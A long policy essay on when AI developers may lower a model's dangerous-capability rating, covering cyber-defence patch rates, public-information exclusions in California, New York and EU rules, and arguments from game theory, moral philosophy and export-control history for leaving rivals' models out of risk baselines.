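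OpenAI has said little about when it would relax the limits on Astra. It told Fortune that it would expand access through Blue once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". This condition is about how well OpenAI's safeguards separate attackers from defenders. OpenAI has not mentioned patched systems, faster repairs or any other improvement in outside defences, either in that statement or in its own announcements. Anthropic's condition for releasing a model like Mythos Preview was also about its own safeguards.

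The expansion through Blue has been modest so far. According to OpenAI's help page, by late November Blue reduced Astra's refusals only in a workspace or organisation that also had approval for Red, and individuals cannot apply for Red. GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter limits and requires Red itself. OpenAI admitted that these limits make the newer models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

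### When better tools favour defenders

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when attackers and defenders both invest more, this can favour attackers at first and defenders later. One of their examples is the search for software flaws.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find each flaw with probability a, defenders independently find each with probability d, and developers fix a share s of the flaws that defenders find. The expected number of flaws that attackers can use is then N × a × (1 − s × d). The table gives invented cases with 100 flaws.

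| Situation | Attackers find | Defenders find | Developers fix | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tools on both sides | 10% | 10% | All | 9 |
| Better tools on both sides | 50% | 50% | All | 25 |
| Excellent tools on both sides | 90% | 90% | All | 9 |
| Excellent tools for defenders only | 10% | 90% | All | 1 |
| Excellent tools on both sides, slow repair | 90% | 90% | 10% | 82 |

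If both sides find the same share of flaws, q, the number that attackers can use is N × q × (1 − s × q). This number rises until q reaches 1 / (2s), then falls. Since q cannot exceed 1, the number never falls if developers fix half or less of what defenders find (s ≤ 0.5), and every improvement in the tools gives attackers more flaws to exploit. The repair shares in 2026 were far below half, although they may rise as developers work through the backlog.

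Real software differs from the model in ways that help both attackers and defenders. When the two sides have similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders who repair them quickly. But programmers keep writing new code, and stronger models find flaws that weaker ones missed. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox months after Mozilla's 271 repairs, and Mozilla patched those too.

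### The time before an ability spreads

Giving defenders a model first is an attempt to create the situation in the fourth row of the table, where only defenders have excellent tools, but this advantage is temporary. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls quickly, so attempts to contain the ability will eventually fail. She called the time between its first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and thought society should use it to prepare.

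In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make the related argument that controls on developing and sharing AI become less practical as more developers can build a dangerous system, so society also has to reduce the harm a given ability does once it has spread. They divide such measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these could be laws that deter attackers, patches that stop the attack, and backups that restore patients' records.

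The buffer after Mythos Preview may be short. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Astra had safeguards, so its arrival did not give everyone the same abilities. But at the rate recorded in the autumn, 15 fixes in about two months, maintainers would need decades to repair the 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported and still listed publicly as open. Even if the list misses many fixes, a year looks too short to repair open-source software unless the work speeds up a great deal.

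Money could help with that. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, partly to pay for automated patching. OpenAI prepared patches for 948 potential flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. The project cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw, which is very little for software that so many organisations depend on.

### Measures that could support a downgrade

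The end of a buffer is no reason to lower a model's level, since time may pass without anyone preparing. A developer would need evidence that people who have the model are now less likely to cause a catastrophe. One possible measure is the share of critical systems with up-to-date patches. An evaluator should count the patches operators have installed, not those developers have released, and give more weight to systems whose failure would do the most harm. Anthropic already makes judgements about such harm, and estimated that for most of its 150 newer partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

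A patch must also arrive before the attack to be useful. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after they find it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. That schedule may be too slow if a model can turn a flaw into a working attack within days.

The average time operators take to install a patch can mislead, and a better measure is the share of systems that remain unpatched when attackers are ready. Suppose attackers need five days to exploit a flaw after a patch reveals it. Four in five operators install the patch in three days and the rest take 60, so the average is about 14 days. If the fast operators cut their time to one day, the average falls to about 13, but a fifth of systems are still open to attack for 55 days.

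Incident rates come closest to measuring the harm itself, but they are hard to interpret. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Defenders may have patched the others in time, attackers may have had easier targets, or some attacks may have gone unnoticed. A low attack rate is an even weaker reason to downgrade a model while safeguards keep most attackers away from it, because the rate shows little about what would happen without the safeguards.

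Repeating the original tests would be more informative. Specialists could switch off the safeguards in a controlled setting, try the same model on current systems, and compare the results with those that led to its safety level. They would need to include software that was not in the first round, because developers have presumably fixed the flaws that Astra exposed. A second test on the same browser could therefore overstate how much defences have improved in general.

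An older model is the best candidate for such a downgrade, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix most of the flaws it could find. In the formula above, if attackers with the older model find 50 per cent of 100 flaws, and defenders with a newer one find 99 per cent and developers fix all of those, an average of half a flaw is left to exploit. OpenAI's Blue tier already gives defenders fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol than from Astra, although OpenAI hasn't said that improved defences are the reason.

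### Old systems that stay unpatched

Many critical systems will not keep up. OpenAI acknowledged in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) that water companies, power suppliers and local governments often defend "complex and aging systems" with few staff and small budgets. It promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, starting with such organisations in the United States. That should help them find flaws and write fixes, but it will help less where a manufacturer no longer supplies updates or operators can't easily shut down a plant to install them.

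Attackers can look for these systems, and if 95 per cent of 10,000 utilities are secure, they still have 500 to choose from. OpenAI's Critical threshold makes this problem worse because it refers to hardened targets. If the best browsers and operating systems improved enough, Astra could fall below the threshold while an old water plant remained as easy to attack as before, and the downgrade would remove a protection from the people who had benefited least from better defences.

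Not every unpatched system makes a catastrophe possible. An attack on one small utility may do local damage, while a flaw that thousands of utilities share could do far more. Operators can also protect old machines without patching them, for example by disconnecting them from the internet or placing newer equipment in front of them. Anthropic recommends stronger authentication and detailed logs because these measures do not depend on any single patch arriving in time. An evaluator should therefore take a sample of the oldest critical systems and test whether someone with the model can disrupt them, and give less weight to the number of missing patches.

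Waiting for the last old system to become safe would also have a downside. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use models without safeguards. A developer could first relax the limits on finding and fixing flaws in a user's own code, and keep the limits on attacks against live systems until tests on old equipment give better results.

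## Publicly available information in California, New York and EU rules

In its 2023 footnote, Anthropic allowed a model's level to fall when dangerous information became public. California and New York have since put a similar idea into law. In both states, risk from information a model gives out does not count as catastrophic if people can find much the same information without a general-purpose AI model. The EU has no such exclusion, but it lets developers skip some safety work by comparing one model with another.

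### California's two versions

California's legislature first passed an exclusion for publicly available information in 2024, in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, critical harm did not include harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person from sources other than a covered model".

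A covered model was one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train, or an expensive modification of such a model. Covered models, their copies and lightly modified versions of them could not serve as sources of public information, but smaller models could, even a rival's. Probably no model on the market was large enough to be covered when the legislature passed the bill, so a developer could have used almost any existing chatbot to show that information was public.

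SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, closed this gap. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident has to involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

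The definition leaves out information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a model of any size that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Information therefore doesn't count as public if people can get it only from a rival's chatbot, however small, or from the developer's own earlier models.

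Legislators added the exclusion in late amendments that also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The exclusion matters less in SB 53 than in SB 1047 because SB 53 does not ban any release. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and what they do when a model reaches one. The exclusion affects which dangers the framework has to cover.

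### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original law concerned "critical harm" to 100 or more people. The amendment replaced this with California's "catastrophic risk", which has a threshold of more than 50 people, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

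The amended text from the New York State Senate contains the same exclusion as SB 53, word for word. The publication requirements differ slightly. In California, a large developer must describe how it "approaches" its thresholds and safeguards, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A developer that wants to rely on the exclusion may therefore have to give a fuller explanation in New York.

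### How far rival models stay out

Anthropic chose to leave rivals' models out of its baseline and can amend its policy, but in California and New York only the legislature can change the exclusion. The statutory wording excludes the models themselves but not everything people produce with them. If someone posts a rival chatbot's answer on a website, the website is, on a literal reading, a source other than a foundation model, so the answer would count as public, though under Anthropic's footnote it should not. Under the state laws, nobody has to trace where a page came from, but information from rivals' models enters the baseline whenever users publish it.

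Specialised AI may also count as a permissible source. A program that only designs proteins, for example, is arguably not "designed for generality of output", so it may not be a foundation model. Anthropic's footnote, however, ruled out such programs as a source.

Without relying on the exclusion, a developer could also argue that its model does not "materially contribute" to a disaster because the attacker could have used a rival's model instead. Neither state specifies what the contribution should be compared with. But if the availability of a rival's model were enough to rebut a claim of material contribution, there would have been little point in ruling out foundation models as sources of public information. A court would therefore have good reason to reject the argument, at least when the model's contribution is information.

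Neither state's rules mention better defences, the other reason Anthropic gave for lowering a level. Better defences could still matter, because a risk counts only if it is "foreseeable and material", and a strong enough defence might make it neither.

### The EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. Independent experts drafted that part for the European Commission and assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

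The code has no exclusion for public information. Its description of the risk from weapons includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, which implies a comparison with earlier barriers, but it gives no date or list of tools for that comparison. Developers must also gather information that does not depend on their own model, and the code suggests studying what other models on the market can do. It also lists the balance between offence and defence as a possible source of risk. Developers can therefore consider public information, better defences and rivals' models in their analysis, but none of these automatically excludes a risk.

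The code is more precise about comparing one model with another. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from differences too small to matter.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

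The developer can then do without independent evaluators for that risk. If the comparison holds for every risk, the developer can also skip the updates it would otherwise send the EU's AI Office every six months about its most capable models. Companies will probably use the comparison mainly between their own models. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the hypothetical example of a company that trains Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

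A developer can use another company's model as the reference only if it has "sufficient visibility" into that model. The code assumes a developer has this visibility into its own models and into any model for which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A rival's closed model will almost never qualify. An open-weight model might, though the weights alone do not show how it was trained. The reference must also have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment that the AI Office knows about, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer therefore cannot use a reckless competitor's latest release as the reference.

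These conditions also make it harder for risk to increase gradually from one model to the next. If a developer skipped part of a model's assessment, the assessment is arguably incomplete, so the model could not serve as the reference for its successor. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped work.

The rule on security is much looser. A model is exempt from the code's security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The downloadable model can come from any company and doesn't need to have been assessed. A closed model can therefore lose its security requirements because a competitor released the weights of a more capable one, a kind of change that Anthropic refused to count. One reason for the exemption is that a thief gains little by stealing a model that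 is worse than a free one. But the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code has no guidance for a model that is weaker overall and still better at virology.

### One instruction in different places

Suppose a model gives a user an instruction that could help cause mass deaths. The table shows how much it matters where else people can find that instruction.

| Where else people can find it | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU code |
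|---|---|---|---|
| A textbook | Does not count if an ordinary person could get the book | Does not count if the textbook's version is substantially similar | Counts, but the textbook is evidence that the model lowers barriers less |
| A rival's very large model | Counts | Counts | Counts; the rival's model can inform the analysis |
| A rival's small chatbot | Does not count if an ordinary person could use it | Counts | Counts; the chatbot can inform the analysis |
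| Nowhere else | Counts | Counts | Counts |

The textbook is harder to classify than it appears in the table. *My takes on SB 1047* points out that a developer could have been liable under the bill for public information that an "ordinary person" could not get, such as material in a specialist library. SB 53 dropped the "ordinary person" wording and added the test of similar form, so an obscure monograph may count as public if the model's answer closely resembles it.

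California's legislators did not define "publicly accessible" in either version, so it is unclear whether the term covers a journal article behind a paywall, a leaked document on a criminal forum or a manual in a language the attacker cannot read. The form of the information may also matter, because a model that translates the manual makes it usable to someone who could not read it.

### Scattered facts and assembled answers

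Much of a model's value to an attacker may come from putting public facts together. Suppose a procedure has 12 steps, each described in a different public paper, and a novice gets each step right 80 per cent of the time when searching alone and 95 per cent of the time with a model. If the steps are independent, the model raises the chance of getting all 12 right from about 7 per cent (0.8¹²) to about 54 per cent (0.95¹²), almost eight times as high, using only public information. Real gains may be much smaller, since Hong and colleagues found little sign in a laboratory trial that help with separate tasks multiplied in this way.

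Under SB 1047, a developer could probably have relied on the 12 papers, because the bill referred to "sources" in the plural and did not mention form. That is harder to argue under SB 53, which refers to "a source" and requires a substantially similar form. The singular is weak evidence, because courts often read it to include the plural. The form requirement is stronger evidence, because an ordered procedure is plainly in a different form from 12 papers that a reader has to find, understand and reconcile.

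Similarity is harder to judge when the model corrects an error in a public source. A textbook may give a procedure with one wrong temperature, and the model may repeat the procedure with the right one. The wording is almost identical, but only the model's version works. Similarity should therefore depend on what a reader can do with the information, not on how many words match.

Personalised help differs most from published information. If a user uploads a photograph of a failed experiment and the model explains what went wrong, no public source contains that answer, although a forum might contain a similar one. SB 53 excludes only information, while the weapons part of its definition concerns "expert-level assistance". An expert who guides a beginner through a task provides help that the beginner's textbooks do not, even if everything the expert says is also in those textbooks.

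If this reading applied to any rearrangement of sources, the exclusion would cover almost nothing, because models nearly always reword and combine them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU code, takes an intermediate position. Its lowest tier for biological and similar weapons includes a model that gathers public information "within distinct domains" or gives step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The next tier includes help that is similar to talking with an expert and that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals.

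That distinction is sensible for personalised help, but it is too lenient when a model assembles public information. Step-by-step guidance with specific parameters could be what the novice with 12 papers was missing. An uplift trial would be a better test. If novices with the public sources do as well as novices with the model in the same time, the two forms are similar enough. Under this test, though, the exclusion would add little to the law, because a model that gives no uplift probably doesn't materially contribute to a disaster anyway.

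### Who has to prove that information is public

SB 53 has no procedure for deciding whether information is public. In practice the developer decides first, since it writes the framework and does the assessments, and no official has to approve them. If the state sued, the developer might have to prove that the information was available, because courts often place that burden on whoever relies on an exception. But the exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so a court could instead require the state to prove that the information was not available elsewhere. That would be difficult, because the state would have to show that no book, website or archive contains something similar.

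The developer also has some protection if it is wrong. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that searched carefully but misjudged how similar a textbook was would probably be protected.

Outsiders may be unable to check a claim that weapons instructions are already public, because a list of where to find them would itself be dangerous. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect public safety, but they must describe the redactions and the reasons for them as far as safety permits, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have provided more scrutiny by requiring a yearly independent audit and giving the Attorney General access to the unredacted safety plan.

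The EU code requires the developer to give the AI Office a detailed justification for why a model's risks are acceptable and to name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If the developer treats a new model as similarly safe to a reference model, it must show that both meet the criteria.

### Whether publication can loosen a duty

The exclusion in SB 53 and the RAISE Act sets no cutoff date, so the baseline moves. Information that only a model could provide in January can fall outside catastrophic risk in June if someone publishes it in between. As with the publication route in Anthropic's footnote, this makes nobody safer. It also doesn't matter who publishes the information. If a developer's own biologists described a dangerous technique in a paper, the paper would be a source other than a foundation model.

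A developer is unlikely to publish weapons instructions just to reduce its paperwork, since doing so would invite lawsuits and public anger. The benefit would also be small, because one published recipe would cover only one of the thousands of questions that a model capable of expert-level help can answer. The model would still be a frontier model under AGORA's copy of SB 53, because the definition depends on the computing power used to train it. A more realistic danger is that a company publishes legitimate research and later cites it as a reason to leave a risk out of its framework.

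The exclusion could also affect what the state learns after an attack. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. If 60 people died after an attacker followed a model's instructions, and a textbook contained substantially similar instructions, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. The state might then never learn that attackers were choosing the model over the textbook, and that preference would be good evidence that the two were not equivalent.

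A developer's own framework can be stricter than the statutory exclusion. OpenAI keeps its 2021 baseline for help to novices, so a guide published in 2026 would not count toward it. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework and, if it moves the baseline to a later date, to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer whose framework copied the exclusion could include newer public information in its baseline without announcing anything.

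California's Department of Technology must review several of SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but "catastrophic risk" is not one of them. The legislature could limit the exclusion to information that was public before a fixed date, or to sources that the developer had no part in publishing. A fixed date would stop new publications from loosening a duty, but over time developers would be responsible for more and more answers that anyone could find in a library. Limiting the exclusion to sources the developer had no part in publishing would avoid that problem, but information released by others could still loosen the duty.

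## Why other companies' models are left out of the baseline

Anthropic's 2023 footnote and the laws in California and New York count information in a published book as public, but not the same information from a rival's chatbot. This distinction is puzzling, because an attacker who can get good instructions from a rival's model needs Claude no more than one who has the book. Anthropic cited a race to the bottom, but otherwise wrote only that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such a risk from its own acceptable, which is closer to a conclusion than an argument. Several arguments support that conclusion, though some no longer apply once nobody can withdraw the rival's model.

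### Three companies with equal models

In the invented example used earlier, ten groups attempt a biological attack each year, and the expected number of successes is 0.01 a year without a model's help and 0.10 with it. Suppose that three companies, A, B and C, have equally capable models, and that a group with access to one of them gains nothing from a second. While all three companies keep perfect safeguards, the expected number of successes stays at 0.01 a year. If one company drops its safeguards, the number rises to 0.10, and it rises no further if the others drop theirs too.

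| What B and C do | Successes a year if A keeps its safeguards | Successes a year if A drops them | A's marginal risk, rivals counted | A's marginal risk, rivals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their safeguards | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One drops them | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Both drop them | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |

If all three companies have dropped their safeguards and each counts the others' models in its baseline, each correctly finds that its own marginal risk is zero, even though together they add 0.09 successes a year. If each leaves the others' models out, each finds a marginal risk of 0.09. These figures shouldn't be summed, because their total of 0.27 is three times the true increase. But they lead every company to keep the safeguards that would hold the risk at 0.01.

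The companies could instead divide the 0.09 equally, which gives 0.03 each and the right total. But each company's share then shrinks as more companies drop their safeguards. With 90 companies, each share would be 0.001, and a model could fall below a fixed threshold just because the number of companies had grown.

The order in which companies act also matters. The first company to drop its safeguards adds 0.09, and the later ones add nothing. Once all three have dropped them, restoring safeguards prevents no attacks until the third company does it. A baseline that includes rivals would therefore restrain companies while all of them are careful, but after one lapsed, the others could follow, and then none would have a reason to restore its safeguards alone.

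### The pressure to cut safeguards

Companies have a commercial reason to drop safeguards even if their policies give them no excuse to do so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how strong that pressure could become. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

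A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same safety level s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is ε × s × e / μ. The cut also adds ε/n to the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster, which is its expected loss. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at s = μ / (e × n). If μ is at least e × n, they take full precautions.

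The table applies the formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2. When μ is 2, the teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team would gain from dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this case, adding teams increases the danger, and so does information about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found some exceptions. For example, if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is then less likely to win. Less enmity always makes the race safer. With three teams, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 33 per cent to zero when no team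 knows any capabilities, including its own, and from 53 to 32 per cent when every team knows all of them.

These percentages don't apply to the misuse of chatbots, because the model has a single winner, while in the three-company example attackers can use any company's chatbot. The mechanism is more relevant, because each team relaxes its precautions a little when the others have, even though a disaster would hurt it as much as anyone. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect or race to the bottom. If a company counted rivals' models in its baseline, its own safety policy would let it relax its precautions because rivals had relaxed theirs.

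### Each company as the other's excuse

A published book stays available whatever Anthropic decides, but a rival's decision about safeguards may depend on Anthropic's. If other companies' models counted toward the baseline, two companies could each go without safeguards because the other had none. Each would measure its added risk as zero only because of what the other did, and neither would have justified giving attackers the help.

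The zeros can also be wrong. If B and C would restore their safeguards once A did, A's decision would make a difference of 0.09. Treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed is reasonable for a book, but much less so for three companies that watch one another closely.

Microsoft's baseline includes open-weight models, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises for making the company's assessment depend on other companies' tolerance for risk. Ziosi and colleagues also raise benchmarking against competitors' models as a concern about marginal risk. Small allowances can add up. If each company allows its model 0.01 more successes a year than the most dangerous rival model, nine releases can raise the annual rate from 0.01 to 0.10 without any company exceeding its own limit.

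### Responsibility when one unguarded model is enough

Jonathan Glover's philosophy paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses people who defend their conduct by claiming that someone else would do the same thing if they didn't. A typical case is a scientist who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory because another scientist would otherwise take it. According to Pomona College's course notes on the paper, *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover accepted that an act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference, but he thought that acts defended this way often have effects that people overlook.

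One error is to treat a tiny contribution as no contribution. In Glover's example, 100 bandits each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. No villager would miss one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for the equivalent of one lunch.

Real AI models may be more like the bandits than like three perfect substitutes. Suppose each unguarded model reaches a random half of the ten groups, because the others don't know about it or can't pay for it. The first such model then adds 0.045 successes a year, the second adds 0.0225, and the third still adds about 0.011. The arms trade is a real example of imperfect substitution. Researchers from the Stimson Center argue in Defense One (2023) that countries can switch to another supplier if the United States refuses to sell them weapons, but that switching has financial, tactical and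 strategic drawbacks.

In some cases, though, one unguarded model is enough. The closest parallel is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither made any difference, so if only the effects of single acts count, neither did wrong. Parfit called this conclusion absurd. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

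Parfit decided whose acts belong to the set by looking for the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In the three-company example, that group is A, B and C, because attackers would still have had a model if only one or two of them had kept their safeguards. A fourth company that kept its safeguards is outside the group. On this view, each of the three companies acts wrongly, even though none of them adds to the harm individually. Anthropic's exclusion of other companies' models from the baseline fits that judgement, since each company must then count the whole harm that the group does.

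In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit later withdrew the appeal to groups and tried to explain the same cases through the expected effects of single acts. If being careful has no downside and the others might still choose it, then choosing it can't make matters worse and might make them better, so each person should choose it. If it does have a downside, someone who is careful alone makes the outcome slightly worse, and the right choice depends on how likely the others are to join in.

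Safeguards inconvenience customers, so Parfit's later view requires weighing that inconvenience against the deaths the safeguards are expected to prevent. Suppose B and C have dropped their safeguards, there is a 1 per cent chance that both will restore them, and each successful attack would kill 10,000 people. A's safeguards then prevent 0.01 × 0.09 × 10,000 = 9 expected deaths a year, which could justify considerable inconvenience. If there is no chance that B and C will restore their safeguards, A's prevent no deaths. Leaving other companies' models out of the baseline is therefore easier to defend on Parfit's 1984 view than on his 1988 one, unless companies can influence each other.

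### What regulators would learn

A government can require all three companies to change at once, so it needs to know their combined effect. If each company reported a marginal risk of zero, an official reading all three reports would find no reason to act, although a rule covering all three would prevent 0.09 successes a year. If each reported 0.09, the official would see a risk to prevent, but might overestimate it by adding the figures.

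Companies could avoid both errors by reporting both figures. For A, these would be 0.09 with rivals excluded from the baseline and zero with rivals included. The difference is the part of the risk that A cannot remove by itself but a common rule could.

### When safeguards prevent nothing

Despite these arguments, A's safeguards are ineffective while B offers anyone an equally capable model without safeguards. Attackers will use B's model, and A's filters will mostly block honest users. Some of those users will also move to B, so the careless company gains customers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning for models that anyone can download. If such a model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, it adds minimal risk, though a comparison at release does not show how much harm could follow later.

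One of Parfit's own examples also supports this side. A hundred miners are trapped underground. The lift that would save them rises if four people stand on a platform, and four are ready to do so. A fifth person could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the five divided the credit equally, the fifth would be credited with saving 20 lives for joining and only ten for leaving, but if he joins, ten people die needlessly. A company whose safeguards prevent no attacks is in a similar position. It might save more lives by paying for DNA order screening or for patches to open-source software.

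This argument is hard to dispute for a single moment, but a safety level applies for months, during which B may withdraw its model, add filters or fall behind in virology. The argument also depends on A judging correctly that B's model is just as useful to attackers, and A has a commercial interest in concluding that it is. OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless since adopted clauses that allow some exceptions to the exclusion.

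### Models that nobody can withdraw

The case for counting a rival's model in the baseline is much stronger when the rival has published the weights and people around the world have copied them. Nobody can then restore the safeguards on those copies. As with a widely distributed book, B can't withdraw the copies in response to A's restraint, and no government can recall them all.

Parfit's examples of poisoning suggest who would be responsible for the harm. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves another person's life by doing something that also kills the poisoned man at once, and does it because the man is about to die anyway. Parfit held X alone responsible, because Y would not have killed anyone if X had acted differently. If Y would have killed the man in any case, both would be responsible. By the same reasoning, a company that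 relaxes its safeguards only because a rival's weights are already public, and does so to help honest users, is not part of the group that causes the harm, but a company that would have relaxed its safeguards anyway is part of that group.

Counting irreversible releases in the baseline would still create bad incentives. Every company with expensive safeguards would benefit when someone else published dangerous weights, and would have less reason to object. A company could even publish the weights of one of its own models and then cite them as the baseline for another, so any exception for irreversible releases would at least have to rule that out.

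The company would also need evidence that attackers can use the public model as well as they could use its own. The weights may be free, but running a large model takes costly hardware and some skill. If only four of the ten groups could run it, the public model would raise the expected number of successes to 4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.001 = 0.046 a year. An equally capable chatbot that anyone could use without safeguards would raise it to 0.10, so the chatbot's marginal risk would still be 0.054.

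It therefore makes sense to keep leaving out models that a rival still controls. A model whose weights can no longer be recalled could be included in the baseline if tests show that attackers do as well with it as with the company's own model. If the company lowers its model's safety level for this reason, the change should apply only to that model, since a more capable successor would add risk again.

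### Export controls and foreign availability

American export law has long taken account of what foreign competitors supply. The government restricts sales of products that could help hostile countries build weapons, and manufacturers complain that those countries buy them elsewhere. The Export Administration Act of 1979, as later amended, recognised this complaint as "foreign availability". The test required that a restricted country could actually get the product from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that an American licence requirement would be ineffective.

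High-performance computers were a prominent case because they can help engineers design nuclear weapons. The government measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In January 1996 it raised the limits above which exporters needed a licence. For countries such as Russia and China, the new limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for buyers with military or weapons connections. Officials relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already widely available and uncontrollable, and that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997.

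*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), later examined the decision. It found that the Stanford researchers had offered no empirical evidence or analysis for their conclusion that the computers were uncontrollable. Subsidiaries of American manufacturers dominated the overseas market and had to obey American rules. Two of three Japanese competitors told GAO they had sold nothing to countries in the same category as Russia and China, and the third did not supply usable data. A German company had made such sales, but Germany, Japan and Britain all had controls similar to the American ones. GAO's analysis suggested that countries in Russia and China's category could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

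The machines that the Stanford researchers called widely available were also American-made. The government was in effect using American companies' exports as a reason to allow more exports, much as an AI company might count its own earlier models in the baseline. The president could revise the limits without a foreign availability analysis, so nobody had to apply the Act's stricter test.

The executive branch also relied on the claim of availability instead of analysing the threat before the decision. Two and a half years later, the Department of Energy finished a study of how the computers could help foreign nuclear programmes, and found that China's programme had the most to gain. Meanwhile the number of export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters sent computers to Russia and China without licences, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons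 laboratory.

The limit kept rising. President Clinton set it at 28,000 MTOPS for countries like Russia and China in August 2000, according to GAO, and President Bush announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000 in January 2002. IT World Canada reported that the administration had concluded other countries would supply the machines if the United States did not. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis. The government again cited widespread foreign availability when it set the limit in 2006 using a new measure of computer speed.

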